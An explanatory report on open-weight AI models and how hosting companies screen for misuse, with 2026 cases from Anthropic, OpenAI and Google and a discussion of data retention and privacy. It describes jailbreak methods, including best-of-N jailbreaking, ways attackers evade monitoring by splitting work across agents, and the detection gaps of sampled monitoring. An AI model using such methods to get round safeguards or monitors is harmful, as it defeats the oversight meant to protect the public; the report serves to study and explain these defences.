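# Open-weight AI models and the central monitoring of misuse

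## What is an open-weight model, and what control does its maker give up?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. The company that makes a closed model keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The difference matters for safety because a company that runs a model on its own servers can examine what people write to it and cut off someone who uses it to plan a fraud or write malware. Once the weights are public, anyone with a suitable computer can run the model without anyone else seeing the exchange.

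### How a prompt becomes a reply

Training a language model means running enormous amounts of text through it and gradually adjusting its weights to improve its predictions of the next piece of text. When training stops, the weights are saved as a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to Moonshot AI's technical card for the model, *Kimi K3*, each weight takes up four bits, so together they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

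To answer a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through the model's layers, and the computer multiplies them by each layer's weights in turn. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. The last one produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary of about 160,000. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, so a 500-token reply takes 500 rounds.

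Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Its designers split nearly every layer into 896 blocks, or "experts", and the model uses 16 of them in each such layer for any one token. The next token may need different blocks, so all the weights have to be quickly accessible, which is why the machine must be so large.

Running the model does not change its weights or require contact with the company that trained it. Who runs the machine varies from user to user. With hosted access, the model runs on someone else's servers. *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) describes how the prompt travels from the user's device to a server, passes through the model there and comes back as a reply. The server's operator can ordinarily read both the prompt and the reply. With local use, the model runs on hardware the user controls, so the prompt never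 leaves that hardware and no outside party sees the exchange.

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on additional data. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original training cost. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, observes that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and why.

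### The powers of a host

A company that hosts its own model can have staff review exchanges or use a classifier, a program that labels each exchange as, for example, harmless or a likely cyberattack. It can block a prompt before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user. It can also ask customers who they are and close the accounts of those who break its rules. Together, these measures make up misuse screening. The company can also patch a faulty model for all users at once, or withdraw it.

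Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that after release, the maker cannot monitor exchanges on other people's machines and has no accounts there to close. The maker can publish a filter with the weights, they note, but a user can trivially switch it off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, that the maker of an open-weight model also cannot guarantee that anyone will install an update. Developers who have built products on the old version inherit its flaws. Filters and patches are therefore optional after release, and although most users have no reason to decline them, the people whom screening is meant to catch do have a reason.

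Two safeguards still come with the weights. The model keeps its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, though further training can remove it, and the licence may forbid harmful uses. Partnership on AI recommends such licences but concedes that enforcing them is hard. A maker that cannot see how people use its model will seldom learn of a breach.

Open-weight and closed models differ most in how far their makers can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If an equally serious fault had been found in that model, OpenAI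 could have taken down its own download page and asked others to do the same.

Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from the big download sites, such as Hugging Face, a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere, and nobody keeps a register of the copies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, an opinion piece in favour of American open-weight models, acknowledges that there is no "kill switch" once people have downloaded a model. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same result, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

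### From fully closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access that makers can give to a model. The table below shows who can monitor how people use the model at each level.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Who can see the exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | The maker, which is the only user |
| Hosted app | Use the model through one application | The maker |
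| API | Send requests from their own software | The maker |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a custom version on the maker's servers | The maker |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the weights | Whoever runs the copy |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and reuse the training material, within a licence | Whoever runs the copy |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | Whoever runs the copy |

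Once a model's weights can be downloaded, its maker can no longer monitor all use of it. Publishing the training data and code as well helps researchers a good deal, but it doesn't change who can see an exchange. Many people loosely call every downloadable model "open source", though the makers of most such models keep the training data and code to themselves, and some attach conditions. Kimi K3 comes under Moonshot's own licence. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, uses the standard MIT licence, which permits almost anything.

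A maker can also choose who gets access to a model, and when. With vetted access, only approved people get the model, such as outside auditors who examine the full weights before they are public. In a staged release, the maker gives the model to progressively larger groups. Casper and colleagues value staged release because it lets the maker watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while it still can.

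The value of a hosted-only stage before release depends on how long it lasts and whether the maker is willing to halt the release. In October 2026 Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced a further-trained version of Kimi K3, available at first only on the company's own services, and promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. About two weeks of hosted use might expose a gross fault, but it is probably too short to learn what criminals would do with a model, and fixing the release date in advance makes it harder for the maker to reconsider.

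### The makers and their machines

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin's list from September 2026 includes Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3. Brand and Lambert's October survey, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), adds the phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis then ranked first among open models. Among American makers, they report that the startup Reflection had just released Beam, a model with 501 billion weights that they judged the strongest American model under a permissive licence. The chipmaker Nvidia had updated its Nemotron family, and Meta had returned to open weights in August with a small model, Muse Glimmer.

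Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest open model in the world by number of weights, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion, the same number as Kimi K3, whose hardware requirements are well documented. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight comparable ones from AMD. Kimi K3 barely fits on a single server with eight of these chips, and it needs at least 16 of Nvidia's slightly older B200 chips. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serving many customers, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) put the price of eight chips of an earlier generation at about $256,000 in early 2025, not including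 the servers around them.

Kimi K3 can run on much less hardware, but more slowly. Downing (2026) reported in *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* that a hobbyist ran it at home at 3.11 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take more than two and a half minutes, and longer in practice because Kimi K3 always generates reasoning before it answers.

Muse Glimmer is at the small end, with 30 billion weights. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) reports in *小扎高调开战闭源AI！推30B智能体模型，消费级显卡就能跑，杨立昆点赞* (2026) that the compressed model takes up less than 20 gigabytes, small enough for a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and that it can carry out tasks offline.

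### Open weights on other people's servers

Few people own a machine that can run the largest models, so much open-weight use is not local. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. Some users run the model on their own hardware. Others run it on a rented machine in a data centre, where the provider knows who is paying but the renter controls the software and decides what it records. In managed hosting, the third arrangement, another organisation runs the model and users send it requests, much as customers of a closed model do.

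Managed hosting is a large business. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, a platform that offers many models through one interface, and all of that text passed through servers run by someone other than the user. The figure comes from *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), in the Chinese edition of People's Daily (人民日报). The article cites it as a sign that the country's open models are doing well, but the figure covers Chinese models generally, not only open ones.

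Use of an open-weight model may therefore still be monitored. Partnership on AI notes that a hosting service that runs models for its users may be able to monitor use in much the way an application's developer can. Such a host could read exchanges, filter them and close accounts, but the host, not the model's maker, decides whether to do so. The host also has less control over users than the maker of a closed model does, because a customer it turns away can use the same model through another host or download it. The power to screen exchanges is thus spread among many companies, and no company has it only when users run the model locally or on a rented machine they control.

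### What openness offers, and the questions it leaves

People have legitimate reasons to want open weights, starting with cost. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a release spares everyone else that expense. Hosted use tends to be cheap too, since any company may offer the same model and undercut the others. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at a third of the price of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.

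Users also gain control. They can keep sensitive data on their own systems and adapt a model for uses its maker never had in mind. For example, a Singaporean programme built SEA-LION v4, a model for the languages of Southeast Asia, on Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers can examine the weights directly instead of sending questions to a service. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its day. When more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find its flaws, though Bengio and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

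Open weights also make users less dependent on the supplier. Solaiman and colleagues note that local hosting secures access to one unchanging version, with no outside dependencies. Customers with a copy on their own disk can keep using it even if the company raises its prices, retires the model or stops serving their country. This follows from the same irreversibility that prevents a maker from recalling a dangerous model.

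Whether central monitoring is worthwhile when people can avoid it by using open-weight models depends on three questions. First, when companies restrict and screen closed models, how many users with harmful aims stop, and how many move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors? Second, how serious is the loss of privacy from screening everyone's exchanges, including those of the great majority who do no harm? Third, after a closed model reaches some level of ability, how long does it take for the first open-weight model to match it? During that lag, anyone who wants that ability has to go through a host that can screen.

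## How do AI companies screen for misuse, and how much do they find?

Companies that host their own models screen for misuse in stages because every stage misses some misuse. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has explained in some detail how its stages fit together, so its Claude Fable 5 is a useful example. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Only a small group of vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.

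### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to find a flaw in a company's software and write code that exploits it. The user first needs an account, and Anthropic doesn't serve some countries. Classifiers, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as smaller AI systems, then check both the request and the model's output. The model may also refuse, as Anthropic has trained it to.

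When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 normally hands it to a weaker model rather than refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), three subjects triggered this at launch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. The user saw a notice and got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable 5 can also be set to refuse outright.

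When a false alarm reroutes a programmer's innocent question, the programmer still gets a decent answer, so Anthropic could set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. They flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

Some users get past classifiers with unusual prompts, called jailbreaks. Anthropic offered outsiders a bounty for a universal jailbreak, one that would let a user use the model as if it had no safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government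 responded with export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic took both models offline. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It is hard to say how much danger this averted. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it's right, the new classifier blocks very little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

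### Attackers and defenders ask for the same things

Security professionals break into computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find flaws before criminals do. Many of their requests to a model are the same ones a criminal would make. Work that serves both attack and defence is called dual use. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories and explained how it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to treat each.

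| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware or ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until the company can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
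| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating a past attack | Allow, apart from false alarms |

High-risk dual use is the difficult category. Anthropic's view is that legitimate and harmful uses differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. A classifier that reads only the text of an exchange can't verify either, because an attacker can also claim that the owner has agreed to the test.

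Knowing who a user is helps a company screen for misuse, but only partly, because some attackers also do what legitimate security researchers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who stole data from software companies and extorted them. This person also claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims through their bug-bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws. Another group in the report included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, one of them a former intern at a security company. They had found previously unknown flaws in a major security product and tested them in their own lab, as an honest researcher would. The group gave itself away by also trying to break into government networks.

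The biology classifiers were very broad at first and later narrowed. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an August 2026 update cut the number of biology queries rerouted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, with most of the reduction in everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and it plans to serve those scientists through vetted access.

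### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, which makes alarms hard to act on. Suppose a host handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

This classifier catches 950 of the 1,000, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 exchanges, which adds about 100,000 false alarms. Just under 1% of the host's roughly 101,000 alerts are therefore real. At five minutes each, a single day's alerts would take about 8,400 hours to review, which is a day's work for more than 1,000 people.

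Cutting the classifier's false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would help, but there would still be about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of alerts would be real.

Adding a second, slower check that looks only at the flagged exchanges is often more practical. It might, for example, examine the account's other activity. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. Then 855 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones remain, so nearly half are real, and about 20 people could read them all. However, the host now misses 145 malicious exchanges instead of 50. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both tend to flag a security student's homework, for example, many more false alerts will remain.

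A host can reasonably respond to a raw alert by sending the request to a weaker model, even if the alert is almost certainly false. Given the numbers above, though, closing the account or calling the police on the same evidence would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. Hosts therefore need the later stages, in which software and staff look at much more than one exchange.

### Misuse that no single exchange reveals

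In some operations, no single exchange looks malicious. In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played most of the people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The apps advertised their members as human and charged users to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people to appear on video calls when users grew suspicious.

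The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, which is permitted. Neither the charges nor the deception was visible within a conversation. A classifier that read all 2.36 million messages one at a time could have cleared nearly every one. Investigators could see the fraud only when they combined the number of personas, the accounts behind them and the apps they served.

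Another user was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers in breach of European trade controls. Most of the work consisted of price requests, tender documents and searches for suppliers, which Anthropic describes as "individually mundane". Attackers can also make misuse harder to detect by using agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. A lead agent can divide a break-in into dozens of small jobs and give each to a separate agent, so that no single exchange contains the whole plan.

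To catch this, a host has to keep exchanges for a while and compare them. Anthropic retains all traffic to Fable 5 and its other models of that class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests, though this reduces users' privacy. Software can search the stored exchanges for patterns, such as many accounts that use the same instructions or connect through the same servers. Staff then investigate the patterns that suggest misuse, and also look outside the service at domain registrations, social media posts and published research.

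If the investigators conclude that an account is abusive, the company closes it, trains its classifiers on what it has learned and passes information to others. In the dating case, Anthropic gave Apple and Google details identifying the apps in their stores, and told other AI companies which of their models the studio was using. In cases of data theft, it also contacted governments and victims.

### What Anthropic caught in 2026

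Anthropic's September report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups them into seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points to the stronger models' safeguards as the reason, and this may well be right, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of those nine months.

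In one of the most serious cases, a Russian-speaking group used Claude at every stage of an espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the operation consistent with the work of the Russian state. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts.

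Anthropic says it "disrupted" this operation, as it says of every case in the report. In cyber operations the disruption often came late. The Russian group had already used Claude to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist ran the campaign for a month on other people's accounts, using API keys (passwords that let software use a paid service) that the owners had left exposed online, so the requests were mixed in with those of legitimate customers.

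Screening did better against propaganda, because a campaign needs time to build an audience. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write political stories for about 70 fake news sites, taking whichever side its clients paid for. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Investigators traced the sites to one Claude account, partly because the agency had registered all the domains within ten weeks and hosted them together. Few real people had read the articles by then. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade the spread of influence operations from one to six.

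### The biology cases

The hardest decisions in the report concern five groups of biologists. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of pain, in ways that might help it spread and evade the immune system. Such "gain-of-function" research can lead to vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's staff investigated because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

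They found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. The company banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI labs. The platform's operator regained access within days.

Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its better models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. As with rerouting, the user gets some assistance, but not the kind that the company fears most.

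In the other three cases the classifiers mostly did not intervene. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) disable the body's defences, which took about an hour. The proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus. Two more researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, for what they said were largely medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep its descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports to a national research programme. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but this work involved experts and new compounds.

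Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz about the chikungunya work in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, which is far easier to establish than intent.

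Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before its release, was less cautious, telling Volz that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. They may be, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can allow all the beneficial work in this field and stop all the harmful work, because the same requests can serve either purpose. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to verified users.

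### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. Between June and October 2026 it released at least four, each about one or two operations. The latest, from 8 October, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

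OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating of any campaign it had disrupted. The rating does not measure ChatGPT's contribution, and people did most of the work. Bot Mutiny notes that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and that OpenAI seldom saw them create campaign material with it. Screening was useful to OpenAI in this case because the operators described their plans to ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them.

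By comparison, the two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) did use ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons about electricity prices, data centres and tariffs. Almost nobody responded, and OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. Together with the LKM case, this suggests that being able to produce text easily isn't enough to attract an audience, though a company that catches campaigns early will see many that don't have one yet.

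Google has a wider view of misuse than the other two. It can examine how people use its own Gemini models, and like Anthropic, it relies on classifiers, protections within the model and closing accounts. It also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports from Google's threat intelligence group, draws on both sources. Google can therefore find traces of AI in an attack even if the attacker used another developer's model or one running on a private machine.

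Google's investigators have found what they believe is the first case of an attacker using AI to develop a "zero-day" exploit, which is code that exploits a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented that. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in September Google described attackers who had moved from simple prompting to agents and were stealing access to paid AI services. By November, Google was warning of a shift to autonomous attacks (*Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*, 2026). Anthropic has separately observed both the agents and the stolen access, which is some reason to trust the two companies on this point.

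### How much goes unseen

None of this is an estimate of how common misuse is. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The total number of networks is unknown, so that could be most of them or a tiny fraction. A rising count could result from more misuse or from better detection.

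The people who get caught are probably not representative of everyone who misuses the models either. Anthropic regards openly malicious requests as a sign that the user is unsophisticated, because a skilled user would make the work look innocent. Some cases began with a tip from outside, which shows that the company's own screening had missed them, and there must be others that nobody reported. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after the research group All Eyes on Wagner alerted it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that the company learned about through WhatsApp.

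Even a company with perfect screening would see only the part of an operation that uses its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its hired workers, and a third model for pictures. If one of the models runs locally, no host sees that part of the operation.

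The companies also stand to gain from these reports, which advertise their vigilance and support their policies. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for storing users' data and verifying their identities. The argument may be sound, but outsiders can't check it against the exchanges. The experts Volz interviewed had reviewed the report.

A host can measure part of what it misses by having testers attack its own safeguards. One of Anthropic's outside testers sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, some disguised with one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. However, each test was a single request, while the dating apps, the equipment buyer and the agent-run break-ins all depended on many requests.

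## What does screening cost users in privacy?

A host that wants to catch misuse spread over many requests has to keep users' requests for a while, and nearly all of them come from people who have done nothing wrong. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on how much of this text a host needs to keep, and both then redesigned what they offer business customers.

### What a host sees and what it stores

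Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the host's server, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. An ordinary host therefore has the text in memory while the model generates an answer. Running a classifier on the text during that time reveals little that the host couldn't already see. Users lose more privacy when the host stores the text, links it to an account and lets people read it.

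By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of requests made through its API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. The logs can contain prompts, replies and classifier results. Business customers with sensitive data can apply for zero data retention, under which the host doesn't store prompts or replies after answering a request. Classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, but the host can't compare it with earlier ones.

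American law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps any uploaded image that its scanner flags as such and has a person look at it. It does this even when the customer has a zero data retention agreement.

Software does most of the screening. By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations with the company's most capable models, according to its help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. When automated systems flag a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026), from DeepLearning.AI.

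Because misuse is rare and classifiers make mistakes, many flagged conversations will be innocent. Strangers will read the conversations of novelists writing murder scenes and nurses asking about overdoses, as well as those of criminals.

### What can go wrong with stored conversations

An access log discourages employees from snooping, but only if someone checks it. Anthropic lets eligible organisations see a record of who has opened their data, but private users have to trust the company's own checks.

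Outsiders can also gain access to stored chats. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz reported it. Chats with DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model that people ran on their own machines were not in the database.

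Courts can order a company to keep user data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a New York judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have erased, including chats users had deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, which wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. The duty to preserve chats ended in September 2025, but the court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case and had no say. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

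Finally, the host may report a user to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers look at the conversation and may report an imminent threat of serious violence. At the time, it was not reporting people at risk of suicide, out of respect for their privacy.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account for content about violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case fell short of the company's threshold for reporting users. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the account had belonged to the person who had just carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have led OpenAI to report this user, but it would also send the police to the homes of many people who were writing fiction or venting. Nobody outside the company can say how many,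 because the number depends on conversations that only OpenAI can see.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies for these models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. This changed nothing for private users, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations with zero data retention agreements. The advisory firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), told its readers that the new rule overrode agreements they had already negotiated and that they could not opt out. These organisations could still use older Claude models on the old terms.

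Forrester also noted that the period matched one in a White House executive order, which set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government before release. It suggested that safety monitoring and government access were now closely linked. But the order covered models rather than customers' conversations, so the matching period is weak evidence for this.

Anthropic's reason for the rule was that some attacks show up only across many requests. One of its examples is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 of them succeeds at least once about 95% of the time. A host that discards each request after answering it has no record that the same question has arrived 300 times.

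Many customers would not accept the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't reconcile the data storage with their privacy obligations. Although Anthropic had promised not to train on the stored data, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its secret questions.

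In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It said the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero data retention on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. A day later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was about to soften its rule. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, and Anthropic opened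 a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in late November.

### Who is still covered

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its help page on the current rule, 30-day data retention remains the default for all six models in the class: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and their restricted Mythos counterparts. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) is therefore more accurate than Willing's headline, which suggests that Anthropic has dropped the requirement.

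Customers have two alternatives to the default. They can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. In the meantime, eligible customers can have zero data retention for a limited time, but only with the three Fable models and for their own internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may offer this option to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the zero-retention option, and its classifiers still check every request as it arrives.

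Anthropic called retention essential in its August risk report, yet a few weeks later the temporary option let selected customers go without it until the replacement was ready. The decision is defensible if those customers are established companies unlikely to plan an attack. But a thief using a company's login credentials would look like the company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists theft of business customers' credentials among the abuses Anthropic has seen, and says such abuses are hard to detect without monitoring.

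### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Convective, a consultancy, uses OpenAI's setup instructions to describe how the system works in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The customer sets aside storage in its own account with Amazon or Microsoft. OpenAI's classifiers then check each exchange as it passes, as they do under plain zero data retention. If a classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the record is, but no copy.

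Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, and can act against the account based on that information alone. The customer receives the full alert and can look up the exchanges in its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can share them in an appeal.

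The system can find patterns only among the exchanges it records. Suppose the classifiers find nothing suspicious in any of an attacker's 50 requests and the sampling rule picks 1% of traffic at random. The system then has about a 40% chance of recording at least one of the requests, but only a 9% chance of recording the two or more it needs to find a pattern. Detection therefore depends heavily on how readily the classifiers refer exchanges for recording. More sensitive classifiers would catch more of the 50 requests, but the system would also store more innocent conversations.

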